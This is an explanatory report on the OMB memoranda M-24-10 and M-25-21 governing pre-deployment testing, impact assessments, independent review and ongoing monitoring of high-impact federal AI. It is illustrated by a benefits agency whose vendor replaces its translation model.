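# OMB Requirements for Ongoing Monitoring of High-Impact Federal AI

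## What do the OMB memoranda cover, and how did they come about?

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, carries out presidential policy on the internal running of the US government. It sets rules for how federal agencies test, approve, monitor and, if necessary, stop using artificial intelligence. It issued the first set, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in March of that year as a memorandum numbered M-24-10. A year later it replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

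Agencies buy some of their AI, and a vendor can change its product after the sale. Suppose a benefits agency wants to use a commercial language model to translate claimants' letters into English so that caseworkers can decide claims. Staff test the model and write up its likely effects, and an official signs to accept the risk. Three months later, the vendor puts a newer model behind the same service. The signed acceptance is still on file, but staff tested a model that the agency no longer uses. The rules for what must happen next bind the agency, not the vendor, and OMB changed their wording between the two memoranda.

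An OMB memorandum is an instruction to agency heads, who must follow it. Outsiders cannot enforce it, and OMB notes in both texts that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A claimant who loses a benefit because of a bad translation would have to rely on other law.

In the memoranda, "must" states a requirement, while "should" and "are encouraged to" state recommendations. A phrase such as "where feasible" can weaken a "must". OMB does not always use these terms consistently. In the body of M-25-21, it writes that agencies "should develop" a policy on generative AI within 270 days, but in the table of actions at the end, it lists the same policy alongside the mandatory items without marking it as optional.

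### Legal basis and chronology

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the memoranda to the AI in Government Act of 2020, in which Congress directed OMB to take public input and then issue guidance to agencies on avoiding bias and other unintended consequences of government AI. OMB still had not issued the guidance by 2022, when Congress repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act and added that the guidance should draw on Executive Order 13960, which President Trump had signed at the end of his first term. That order lists nine principles for federal AI, one of which is that it be "regularly monitored". Neither President Biden nor President Trump has rescinded the order.

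President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required OMB to set minimum practices, including continuous monitoring of deployed AI, for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. OMB published a draft two days after the order, so the drafting must have begun earlier. It issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024 and gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using any AI that did not.

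In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and on 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which gave OMB sixty days to revise M-24-10. OMB issued M-25-21 seventy days later, on 3 April 2025. The new memorandum rescinded M-24-10 and gave agencies 365 days to document the minimum practices for their regulated uses. That period ended on 3 April 2026, although Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* gives the date as 15 April.

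The two statutes still required a memorandum after the order was revoked. This partly explains why the two memoranda are similar, but Friedler and Selbst think they are more alike than the law required. Both define AI in the same way, require minimum practices for certain uses, and forbid those uses when an agency fails to carry out the practices. Friedler and Selbst say this is because any large organisation needs an "intermediate instrument", a document specific enough to act on and general enough to fit both a detector of invasive bullfrogs and a suicide-risk score for veterans. OMB's single technical office could not supervise thousands of uses itself, so OMB prescribes procedures and leaves most substantive judgments to the agencies. Neither memorandum sets a general accuracy threshold that a changed model would have to meet.

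Their history also traces the substance of M-24-10 to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House white paper of October 2022. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so she has a stake in this account. But the textual evidence is good, because the two documents share whole phrases about testing a system in its "real-world context". Executive Order 14110 had also pointed OMB to the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. OMB instead named the effects on people that agencies have to manage.

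The continuity has limits that affect what happens after approval. By Friedler and Selbst's count, the text shrank from about 14,700 words to about 9,700. OMB dropped the requirements to notify people harmed by an AI-based decision and to let them opt out, along with all explicit discussion of equity. For several other cuts, Friedler and Selbst cannot tell whether OMB was removing surplus words or changing policy, and an agency official comparing the two texts faces the same doubt.

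Later documents have built on M-25-21. In December 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on the purchase of large language models. In it, OMB advises agencies to check freely licensed models against M-25-21's requirements before use, and so treats M-25-21 as still in force. M-26-04 expires after two years, as Lawfare notes. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, was still applying M-25-21's definitions to federal hiring, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

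### Which uses the minimum practices reach

The minimum practices, which include testing before deployment and monitoring afterward, apply only to uses with serious consequences. They don't apply, for example, when a vendor changes the model an agency uses to summarize meetings.

M-24-10 regulated two categories of AI, rights-impacting and safety-impacting. AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect. That effect had to be on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, on equal opportunities in fields such as housing and employment, or on access to critical government services. AI was safety-impacting if its output set off an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment,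 critical infrastructure or strategic assets. A use could belong to both categories, and agencies had extra duties for rights-impacting uses.

M-25-21 has one category, high-impact AI. A use falls into it when the AI's output is a principal basis for what the agency decides or does, and the result has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
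- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive and classified information

The later memorandum drops the environment from the list, but Friedler and Selbst call the set of covered AI "largely consistent" across the two memoranda.

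Whether a use is covered then depends on the phrase "principal basis", which OMB uses in both memoranda's definitions but does not define. OMB wrote "*a* principal basis" rather than "*the* principal basis", so an output can qualify even when the official also relies on other evidence. A caseworker who has read a claimant's letter only in machine translation relies on the translation for most of what she knows about the claim. If the same software only corrects the spelling in her reply, it is hard to call its output a basis for anything.

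Most real uses lie between these two, typically with a person reviewing what the AI produces. Human review does not by ittake a use out of the high-impact category, since the memorandum states that "A high-impact determination is possible whether there is or is not human oversight". But a footnote adds that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact field without meeting the definition, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. The AI Bill of Rights would have set a broader test, covering any system with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, which many advisory tools would meet. OPM has since read "principal basis" narrowly for hiring tools whose output an official independently reviews, as ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* describes.

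To spare agencies from arguing every case afresh, OMB lists purposes that it presumes to fall within the definition. M-24-10 had twenty-eight entries across two lists, with some overlap, and M-25-21 has fifteen. Some examples from the current list:

- **Health care.** The list includes patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. The Department of Veterans Affairs scores patients' care needs with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and Friedler and Selbst cite it to show that a model need not be complex to be high-impact. OMB rules out any exemption for technical simplicity.
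- **Federal employment.** Pre-employment screening, pay, promotion, discipline and termination all appear.
- **Public spaces.** The presumption covers biometric identification that compares one person against many, such as face recognition in a crowd.
- **Translation.** It counts when responses are legally binding, or when the exchange directly informs an agency decision. The benefits agency's letters would come under this entry. M-24-10 had presumed live translation of such exchanges to be rights-impacting only when no competent human translator was present, so here the newer list is the wider one.

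The list of uses presumed to be high-impact no longer includes election infrastructure, monitoring students, detecting emotion or deception, copying a person's voice or likeness without consent, or making recommendations about child custody. Such a use can still be high-impact, because the list is not exhaustive and the general definition still applies, but the agency now has to reach that conclusion without a presumption.

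A change in the wording that introduces the lists may matter more than the missing entries. Under M-24-10, a use was presumed to be regulated if it would "control or significantly influence the outcomes" of a listed activity. Only the agency's Chief AI Officer (CAIO) could lift the presumption, after a documented risk assessment, and could not delegate the decision. The M-25-21 list instead covers AI that "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action" in a listed field. Read literally, this means an agency must decide whether the AI is a principal basis, the hardest part of the definition, before the presumption applies. An agency that decides it is not might conclude that it has nothing to record. But under the body of the memorandum, an official who finds that a use in a listed category does not meet the definition "must submit written documentation to notify the CAIO".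 Requiring a record in both cases seems the better reading, because the written notice would otherwise have little effect, but the text does not settle the question.

### What falls outside

The memoranda cover AI "developed, used, or acquired by or on behalf of covered agencies", which includes AI that agencies buy as well as AI they build. Covered agencies include independent regulatory agencies, but not the Government Accountability Office, the Federal Election Commission, or government-owned laboratories that contractors run.

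Two exclusions concern national security. The first applies to AI "when it is being used as a component of a National Security System", a class of systems that federal statute defines. For this AI, OMB refers agencies to other policies, such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. A Defense Department hiring tool that is not part of such a system is still covered by the memoranda. The White House continues to make separate policy for this area. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential directive calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and for the protection of advanced models from foreign adversaries.

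The second exclusion depends on which agency uses the AI. Elements of the intelligence community need not apply the minimum practices to any of their AI, though OMB encourages them to do so. The exclusion therefore covers even ordinary office software, such as an intelligence agency's hiring tool.

The memorandum also excludes basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to develop particular AI applications for agency use. The exclusion covers a government astronomer who sorts galaxies with a neural network, but not a team building a tool to rank its own agency's disability claims. This distinction is hard to apply consistently in practice. NASA reported 18 uses of AI for 2024 and 425 for 2025, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes a spokeswoman who attributed the increase to reporting changes, including the addition of research uses that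 the agency had previously left out.

OMB also excludes an agency's regulation of other people's AI, its examination of a product because the product is the target of an enforcement action, and its work on general testing standards. Software that follows only human-written rules does not count as AI. A small, short pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies it, though the agency must still apply them "where practicable".

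### Officials, records and the thing approved

Each agency must have a Chief AI Officer (CAIO). Under M-25-21, the CAIO sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, tracks those uses centrally, establishes processes for measuring their performance, and oversees compliance. Only the CAIO can grant a waiver, which is a written decision to excuse a specific use from one or more of the practices. The role has shifted in emphasis, and the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes CAIOs as advocates for adoption "rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". Someone other than the CAIO may accept the risk of a given use. OMB wants that decision made "at the lowest appropriate level", preferably by someone answerable for the program's results.

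Most agencies must update an AI use case inventory at least once a year, send it to OMB and post it online. The Defense Department and the intelligence community are exempt. FedScoop reported about 3,600 entries in the combined inventory for 2025, but that figure includes planned, pilot and retired uses, and many entries are not high-impact.

A separate, older procedure governs security. Under Circular A-130, OMB's general policy on information management, an official grants an information system an authorization to operate (ATO) before it goes into service. The ATO is a finding that the system's security risk is acceptable. In M-24-10, OMB told agencies to enforce the AI practices through existing mechanisms wherever possible and gave the ATO as an example. In M-25-21, the acceptance of AI risk "is separate from, and does not supersede" the authorization. The benefits agency needs both the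 ATO and the acceptance of AI risk, because a current ATO establishes that the translation service is secure enough to run but doesn't cover whether the new model translates Vietnamese as well as the old one did.

OMB defines an AI *model* as a component of an information system that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. An AI *system* is the software, application or tool that works wholly or partly by these techniques. The statutory definition of a system excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. But OMB defines high-impact AI by its output, without using the word "system", so an assistant inside an office suite can probably still qualify if officials use what it writes to decide claims. A *use case* is a particular application of AI to an agency task.

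In the benefits agency, the model is the vendor's language model, the system is the case-management software that calls it, and the use case is translating claimants' letters for decisions on their claims. The impact assessment, signature and inventory entry apply to the use case. When the vendor replaces the model, the use case keeps the same name and purpose, and its inventory entry can stay unchanged.

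## What must an agency do before it approves a high-impact use?

An agency must test the AI, write an impact assessment, get an independent review, and have an official sign to accept the remaining risk. OMB required the testing, assessment and review in M-24-10 and added the signature in M-25-21. The resulting documents describe the model as it was before it went into service. If the vendor later replaces the model, they are the agency's main basis for comparison with the new one.

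### Testing before deployment

M-24-10 required agencies to test enough to ensure that the AI, and any component relying on it, would work in its intended real-world context. Test conditions should match actual use "as closely as possible", and testers should consider feedback from the staff and customers who use the service. For the benefits agency, that means testing on the kind of letters claimants send, with bad handwriting, blurry phone photographs and two languages in one paragraph, rather than relying only on a vendor's score on clean, edited prose.

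The duty in M-25-21 is shorter. Agencies "must develop pre-deployment testing" and plans for reducing risk that "reflect expected real-world outcomes", and must identify expected benefits. OMB titled the paragraph "Conduct Pre-Deployment Testing", so agencies must run the tests as well as develop them. The move from conditions to outcomes matters more than the word "develop". An outcome here would be whether a caseworker who reads the machine translation reaches the decision she would have reached from a good human one. That is a better measure than how closely the two translations resemble each other, but an agency could use tidy sample letters to measure it and still meet the requirement. Elsewhere, M-25-21 encourages but does not require agencies to test purchased AI "in real-world conditions", "where practicable".

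OMB also dropped an instruction about poor results. Under M-24-10, agencies "should" show through testing that the AI would deliver its benefits with its risks sufficiently mitigated, and "should" not use it if testing did not show this or if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. OMB described the rule more strongly in its reply to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), writing that the memorandum "directs agencies not to use AI" in such a case. The closest instruction to use "must" was in the paragraph on independent evaluation, which required reviewers to ensure that expected benefits outweighed potential risks.

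None of these sentences is in M-25-21. The memo says agencies "must cease the use of the AI" if proper risk mitigation is impossible, but this rule does not cover uses whose benefits are small. The comparison of benefits and risks is missing from the memo's testing and assessment paragraphs, but it remains in Executive Order 13960, under which the benefits of federal AI should "significantly outweigh the risks". The IRS (2026) has copied that principle into its own AI policy and requires its AI to follow it.

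M-24-10 also required agencies to test whether rights-impacting AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups than for others, because an average can hide such a gap. Suppose the benefits agency tests 900 letters in Spanish and 100 in Vietnamese, and finds serious errors in 9 of the Spanish letters and 15 of the Vietnamese ones. The overall error rate is 2.4%, which may look acceptable, but the rate is 1% for the Spanish letters and 15% for the Vietnamese. Language isn't itself a demographic group, though here it would track national origin closely. M-25-21 no longer requires this comparison, but the agency can still make it, and the law against discrimination gives it a reason to.

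Some commenters on the draft of M-24-10 wanted a central approval that every agency could rely on, and suggested FedRAMP, the government's standard security review for cloud services. OMB refused because testing a text summarizer on news articles differs from testing it on applications for veterans' benefits. In M-25-21, OMB somewhat softens that position. Agencies must reuse assessments of AI performance and, where possible, should streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. If a service worked well on another office's Spanish housing forms, a benefits agency would have a reason to try it, but very little evidence of how well it would handle Vietnamese disability letters.

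### Testing a model the agency cannot inspect

An agency that buys access to a commercial language model will often have no access to its code or training data. Under both OMB memoranda, an agency without access to the source code, models or data "must use alternative test methodologies", such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining results. The agency does not have to show that it first asked for access. OMB does not discuss how much either method can prove.

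By querying the service, staff can see how it behaves for a customer, with the vendor's filters and hidden instructions in place. They choose the letters, see every translation and can ask a Vietnamese speaker to mark them. The results apply only to the letters tested and the day of the test. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so staff would need to send each letter more than once. Even if 300 letters drawn at random produce no serious error, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Staff also cannot learn from querying why the model made a mistake or what data the vendor trained it on, and they cannot tell which version of the model answered unless the vendor labels its outputs reliably.

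Sending the data to the vendor makes sense when a test is too large for the agency to run. The vendor can run it on a named version and inspect the model when something fails. But the agency then has to trust that the vendor tested the model it sells, with the settings customers get, and reported every run. OMB asks only for "results", and a single percentage would arguably satisfy that. The agency can learn more if it asks for all the raw outputs, keeps the correct answers to itself, and runs a sample of the same letters through the live service. Staff would also normally have to remove names, diagnoses and bank details from claimants' letters before sending them to the vendor.

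A vendor that receives the test data may also train on it. OMB warns in M-25-21 that a model trained on validation data can learn "spurious correlations" that make it look accurate in tests and perform worse in real use. A translation model trained on the agency's letters and their approved translations may reproduce those translations very well but translate new letters no better than before. This would also make later comparisons unreliable, because a new version trained on the old test letters can score higher even when it has become worse at translating everything else.

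The warning against vendors training on test data is weakly worded. Under M-24-10, agencies "should ensure, as appropriate" that vendors were not directly relying on test data for training. Under M-25-21, checking for this is one of several steps that agencies, "where practicable, are encouraged" to take. The warning also conflicts with OMB's aim of sharing data. CAIOs must ensure that agencies appropriately inventory, share and release the data they use to test AI, and a vendor can train on anything an agency publishes. OMB recognized this in M-24-10, where the warning expressly covered test data that the agency itself had released.

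An agency can avoid much of this problem by releasing one set of letters and withholding another. But using the withheld letters in queries sends them to the vendor's servers, so the agency also needs a contract term that forbids training on them. OMB recommends but does not require such a term for federal data generally.

### The impact assessment

Under M-25-21, an agency must complete an impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact use. The document must cover at least these seven elements:

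1. **Purpose and expected benefit**, with specific metrics or qualitative analysis, compared with the agency's existing process.
2. **Data and model capability**, with a summary of the data behind the AI's design, development, training, testing and operation, how someone collected and prepared it, and whether it suits the purpose. Where applicable, the summary must describe any information about legally protected classes.
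3. **Potential impacts** on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the impacts of using or not using the AI. The agency should also describe any planned mitigation.
4. **Reassessment**, with a schedule, the requirements that apply after a significant modification, and the testing process.
5. **Costs**, with a summary of direct costs and any expected savings.
6. **Independent review**, including the reviewer's comments.
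7. **Risk acceptance**, with the signature of the person accepting the risk.

The assessment in M-24-10 covered purpose, risks and data. OMB has since added costs and a reassessment plan, and has moved the review into the same document. It has also made the comparison with not using the AI more explicit, which is right because waiting six weeks for a human translator also harms a claimant. But OMB cut much of the detail about risk. M-24-10 said that agencies should examine how the AI and the wider system might fail, including failures that users cause. For example, a caseworker might stop checking translations because they read fluently, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

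The data summary is the hardest element to write for a purchased model. Under M-24-10, agencies that could not get the data after a reasonable effort had to obtain "sufficient descriptive information" from the vendor instead. Commenters had objected that training sets were too large to document exhaustively and that disclosure could expose trade secrets. OMB replied that the phrase allowed for detailed summaries, but it refused to drop vendors' data from the assessment, citing research that flawed training data affects how a model performs. M-25-21 requires a summary in every case and has no fallback, so it is unclear what an agency should write when a vendor discloses almost nothing. The agency could at least record that the vendor refused, so that the reviewer knows where the gap is.

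### Independent review and the signature

Under M-24-10, the CAIO, an AI oversight board, or another suitable office that already had testing duties was responsible for the evaluation. The evaluators had to read both the impact assessment and the results of real-world testing. Under M-25-21, a reviewer within the agency "who has not been involved in the development" reviews the impact assessment. The assessment's seven elements do not include test results. An agency can include them, and probably should, because the reviewer could otherwise see a summary of the test data without learning how the model performed.

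"Development" is also a poor test of independence when a vendor developed the model. A literal reading would let the agency appoint as reviewer the employee who chose the product or wrote its instructions. Counting that work as development would be more sensible, because it shapes what the system does, but the text is ambiguous.

OMB requires only that the reviewer's comments go into the file and reach the person accepting the risk when that person decides, so the reviewer has no veto. The IRS specifies that a team of specialists from several business units carries out the review and records the outcome in the agency's AI inventory before the responsible official accepts the risk. The inventory must also show that official's name and the date of approval.

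The signature is an improvement on M-24-10 because the file under M-25-21 now shows who accepted the risk. OMB prefers that the signer be an official answerable for the program's results, who knows how a wrong decision affects a claimant. That official may also manage the backlog the tool would shorten, which is a reason to want the reviewer's comments in writing. OMB sets no general pass mark, so this official decides whether a 15% error rate in Vietnamese is tolerable, and M-25-21 does not require the official to give reasons.

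### The approval file as a baseline

To compare a changed model with the approved one, staff need to be able to rerun the original tests under the same conditions. The table lists what they would need from the file and what OMB requires agencies to record before approval.

| Item | Why a later tester needs it | What the memoranda require |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | To know which model passed | Neither memorandum names it |
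| Settings, such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words | The same model can answer differently under other settings | Neither memorandum names them |
| Instructions that the agency sends with every letter | A change in their wording can change the translation | Neither memorandum names them |
| Test cases | The new model has to translate the same letters | M-24-10: documentation of the test data's preparation and quality. M-25-21: a summary of the data. Neither expressly requires the cases themselves |
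| Outputs | To find the letters that got worse, even if the average did not move | M-24-10: test results for the independent evaluator. M-25-21: not named |

The file should also record how staff graded the translations, because a stricter grader could make the new model look worse than the old one.

An agency could probably meet M-25-21's testing and reassessment requirements without recording enough detail for anyone to rerun its test. For example, its file might record only that staff tested 1,000 letters, found serious errors in 2.4% of them and will repeat the exercise every year. It is reasonable, though a stretch of the text, to argue that M-25-21 requires more than the table suggests. Agencies must document that they have implemented the minimum practices, and the reassessment element must describe how they will test again, which is hard to do without saying what they tested before.

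OMB's reporting form also has no field for the model version, settings, test cases or test outputs. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists multiple-choice questions on whether an agency has tested a deployed high-impact use, assessed it and had it independently reviewed. Agencies can also enter the vendor's name and describe the evaluation data.

Staff may also test without documenting it. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), IRS teams told the Treasury's tax inspector general that they had checked the quality of the data behind five high-impact uses, but only one of the five had documentation of the testing. These checks covered data rather than a vendor's model, but missing records would cause a later tester the same trouble in either case.

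Records law protects only some of this material. In its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, the National Archives advises that prompts and outputs are likely to be federal records if an agency saves them in its own system and uses them for official business. Test translations that an official relied on before signing would seem to qualify, but outputs stored only on a vendor's platform may not. The agency may also be able to destroy some records early, because the National Archives allows agencies to discard "intermediary" records once they have created the document that follows from them. If raw test outputs count as intermediary, an agency could lawfully delete all 1,000 translations as soon as it had written the test report.

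## What monitoring and human review must follow approval?

After an official signs to accept the risk, the agency has to keep checking that the AI works acceptably. OMB's M-24-10 required ongoing monitoring, with a human review at least once a year and after any significant modification, OMB's term for a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Each review had to include new tests and be overseen by someone not involved in developing or operating the system.

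M-25-21 still requires monitoring, testing and periodic human review. But agencies have to test and review only "where feasible", they choose the interval, and nobody from outside the project has to oversee the reviews. The memo expands one requirement, in that agencies must now design all their monitoring of high-impact AI to detect changes to the system after deployment, which would include a vendor replacing the model.

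Brookings described the 2025 practices as in line with the earlier ones, which is fair for the list of practices, but the details differ a good deal.

| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| What monitoring looks for | Must cover degradation and changes in the AI's impact on rights and safety | Must cover unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes to its context or data |
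| Human review | Must take place at least annually and after significant modifications | Must be periodic, "where feasible", with no set interval |
| Testing after deployment | Each review must include new testing in a real-world context | Must take place "where feasible", with no mention of real-world context |
| Oversight of the review | Must include an internal authority not directly involved in development or operation | Not mentioned |
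| Discrimination | Agencies must monitor rights-impacting AI specifically for it | Covered only as one of the adverse impacts that may violate civil rights law |
| Security | Agencies should monitor for attacks specific to AI and defend against them | Testing and review must look for adverse impacts on security, "where feasible" |
| New or updated features | Agencies should introduce them gradually "where possible" | Not mentioned |
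| Response to problems | Agencies must reduce new risks, and must update or repeat practices that a significant modification has weakened | Agencies must implement "appropriate mitigations" |
| Impact assessment | Agencies should update it periodically | Agencies must update it periodically, "as appropriate" |

### Why OMB separated monitoring from review

OMB's public draft of November 2023 covered monitoring and human review in one clause, under a heading about monitoring and "thresholds for periodic human review", but the clause set no thresholds. It already required review at least once a year, extra review after significant modifications, renewed testing and outside oversight, so OMB did not add these requirements in response to public comments. The review in the draft was meant only to determine whether the agency's existing precautions adequately addressed any new risk.

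OMB then split the clause in two for the final text, writing in its response to comments that it had "decoupled" the requirements. Monitoring would mostly track technical performance, while human review would be "a more holistic assessment" of whether the context, risks, benefits and agency needs had changed. But the final memorandum still describes the reviews as part of the monitoring process. Its table of actions also cites the monitoring paragraph as the source of the annual review, which looks like a leftover from the draft.

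Automated monitoring and human review catch different problems. At the benefits agency, software could send the same fifty letters to the translation service every week and raise an alarm if the translations got worse. But someone would have to talk to the caseworkers to learn that they had begun pasting in medical records, which nobody had tested the tool on, or that the agency had since hired two Vietnamese translators and no longer needed the tool for letters in Vietnamese.

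In M-25-21, OMB again covers testing and human review in one sentence, with a single purpose, "to identify any adverse impacts to the performance and security of AI functionality". Reviewers no longer have to ask whether the agency still needs the AI, though the impact assessment partly addresses this by comparing the AI's expected benefit with the agency's existing process. OMB previously said agencies "should" update the assessment periodically. They now "must", and they have to use "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes". A target variable is the quantity the agency measures, such as the share of claims that caseworkers decide correctly.

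### The annual minimum

An agency can review a system after a modification only if it knows about the modification, but M-24-10 required an annual review whether or not the agency knew of any change. If the vendor replaced the model in March without telling its customers, and the agency's annual review fell in December, staff would retest the service then and might well find that it had become worse. Nine months is a long time for claimants to receive bad translations, but the rule at least limited the time an unnoticed change could go untested to about a year.

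M-25-21 has no such limit. An agency must include a reassessment schedule in its impact assessment, because the words "where feasible" do not apply to that requirement. But a schedule of one review every three years would satisfy the wording. OMB moved closer to NIST's approach by leaving the interval to the agency. The risk management text reproduced by myctrl.tools, a website that collects compliance controls, likewise leaves each organisation to decide how often to conduct its reviews.

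OMB kept an annual check on waivers, so a CAIO who excuses a use from the monitoring requirement must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. Oddly, this means an agency must review a waiver every year but can let several years pass between reviews of a system it does monitor.

Independent oversight has also weakened. Under M-24-10, the overseer of a review could not have been directly involved in developing or operating the system. Excluding operators matters for purchased AI, because the office that runs a product usually did not develop it. M-25-21 does not specify whether the independent reviewer of the impact assessment must review it again when the agency updates it. It would make sense to require this when the update changes facts that the reviewer relied on, because the reviewer's comments could otherwise be about a model that the agency no longer uses.

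### What "where feasible" qualifies

M-25-21 states, "Agencies must conduct testing and periodic human review of AI use cases, where feasible". "Where feasible" most naturally applies to both testing and review. Someone could argue that it applies only to review, the nearer of the two, which would make testing unconditional. But that reading seems strained because the qualifier follows a comma and the words "of AI use cases", which apply to both activities.

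The qualifier does not apply to the rest of the paragraph. The next sentence requires agencies to design their monitoring to detect changes, with no exception for feasibility. Agencies must also implement appropriate mitigations and keep proper documentation of the system and its use. OMB adds "where possible" only to the last item, developing processes that make the evaluation traceable and transparent. An agency that could not retest a model would therefore still need another way to find out whether the model had changed.

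OMB does not define "feasible", name the official who decides, or require a written reason. The rules for waivers are much stricter. Only the CAIO can grant one, after a written risk assessment, and only if meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The CAIO must report the waiver to OMB within thirty days, and the agency must generally publish a summary. If an agency could use "where feasible" to skip testing and review entirely, it could avoid the waiver rules without leaving any record.

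For that reason, "where feasible" is better read as limiting how much an agency must do and by what method, with a waiver required for any agency that wants to do nothing. If the translation service handles 10,000 letters a month, bilingual staff cannot feasibly check them all, but they can check a random sample of 200. Letters in Marshallese are a harder case if nobody at the agency reads the language. The agency could pay an outside translator to check thirty of them, but this would be expensive for the number of claimants involved. OMB does not say whether expense alone can make a review infeasible. It does tell agencies that risk management should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk", which suggests that agencies may give cost some weight.

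### Detecting changes to the system

M-24-10 required agencies to monitor all regulated AI for degradation and for changes in its impact on rights and safety. It mentioned "changes to the system after deployment" only in the additional paragraph on discrimination by rights-impacting AI, as one possible cause. M-25-21 reuses that list of causes almost word for word but applies it to the monitoring of every high-impact use. The new duty therefore covers an AI tool that controls a dam's floodgates, which the discrimination paragraph covered only if the tool also affected rights.

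The wider duty also changes what an agency has to look for. Staff at the benefits agency would detect a change in impact only after claimants had started getting worse decisions, and by then some would have lost money. By monitoring for changes to the system itself, staff could learn of the new model on the day it arrives and retest it before they had any evidence of harm. For a purchased model, this is arguably the most valuable requirement in the paragraph.

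OMB requires agencies to design their monitoring to detect changes, so an agency could comply and still miss one. OMB also does not specify how quickly the monitoring should detect a change or how small a change it should pick up. A weekly test on fifty letters would probably reveal that a new model had stopped translating Vietnamese, but it could easily miss a rise in serious errors from 2% to 4%.

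M-25-21 is also vaguer about what to do after finding a change. "Appropriate mitigations" could mean almost anything. OMB gave examples in M-24-10, such as updating the AI or requiring stricter human intervention. It also required agencies to update or repeat, as appropriate, any other minimum practices that a significant modification had made less effective. If a change made the training material inaccurate, for instance, the agency had to correct it. (Both memoranda also require agencies to stop using AI in some circumstances.)

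OMB has also dropped its advice to introduce updated features gradually. The benefits agency might have sent a tenth of its letters to the new model for a month and left the rest with the old one. That would have limited the harm and let staff compare the two models directly. A gradual switch works only when the vendor lets customers choose when to change models.

### Monitoring for discrimination

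A vendor's update can improve a model's average performance but make it worse for one group. In the benefits agency's earlier test, staff found serious errors in 9 of 900 Spanish letters and 15 of 100 Vietnamese ones. Suppose they repeat the test after an update and find serious errors in 2 of the Spanish letters and 20 of the Vietnamese ones. An agency that tracks only the overall error rate would record an improvement, from 2.4% to 2.2%, even though the rate for Vietnamese letters rose from 15% to 20%.

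Under M-24-10, OMB required agencies to monitor rights-impacting AI for discrimination against protected classes, and to reduce any they found. M-25-21 has no separate requirement for discrimination, but testing and review must identify adverse impacts "including those that may violate laws governing privacy, civil rights, or civil liberties". An agency could hardly identify unlawful discrimination without comparing groups, so there is a good argument that it must still compare them, at least where feasible. But officials who plan the monitoring now have to infer this, and could miss it if they read the paragraph quickly.

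The earlier requirement also had a practical weakness, because agencies often do not know the race or national origin of the people they serve, and the Paperwork Reduction Act makes it slow to start asking. Some commenters on the draft wanted OMB to make this data easier to collect, while others did not want agencies to collect more of it. In response, OMB focused the final memorandum on data that agencies could already access easily. This is enough for the translation service, because every letter shows what language the claimant writes in, but an agency that screens tax returns might have no comparable data.

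### Evidence from caseworkers and claimants

Periodic human review examines how a system performs over many cases. Human oversight, in which a caseworker checks an output before acting on it, concerns individual decisions. So do appeals, which start only when a claimant objects. Neither can replace periodic review, but both produce evidence that reviewers can use.

Under M-25-21, agencies must ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". In M-24-10, OMB more specifically told agencies to identify the decisions in which the AI could not act without additional human oversight. Neither memorandum requires agencies to count how often staff correct or reject the AI's output, although this would be an easy way to monitor a vendor's model. If caseworkers at a benefits agency usually send back 3% of translations for correction, and the figure jumps to 8% in one week, the agency should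 find out whether the vendor has changed something.

A low or steady figure is harder to interpret, because the translations may be good or the caseworkers may have stopped checking them. In M-24-10, OMB called this tendency to favor a machine's suggestions "automation bias" and required agencies to combat it through training, assessment and oversight of operators. OMB no longer names the problem in M-25-21, but it still requires agencies to assess operators and to give them periodic, system-specific training so that they can interpret the output and manage its risks. An agency could assess caseworkers by including a few translations with known errors in an exercise and counting how many they catch.

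The same exercise would show whether the training still suited the model. Caseworkers who learned to look for garbled sentences might catch most of an older model's mistakes. They would do much worse with a new model that wrote fluent English but occasionally left out the word "not". Their correction rate would fall, and the agency might conclude that the new model was better.

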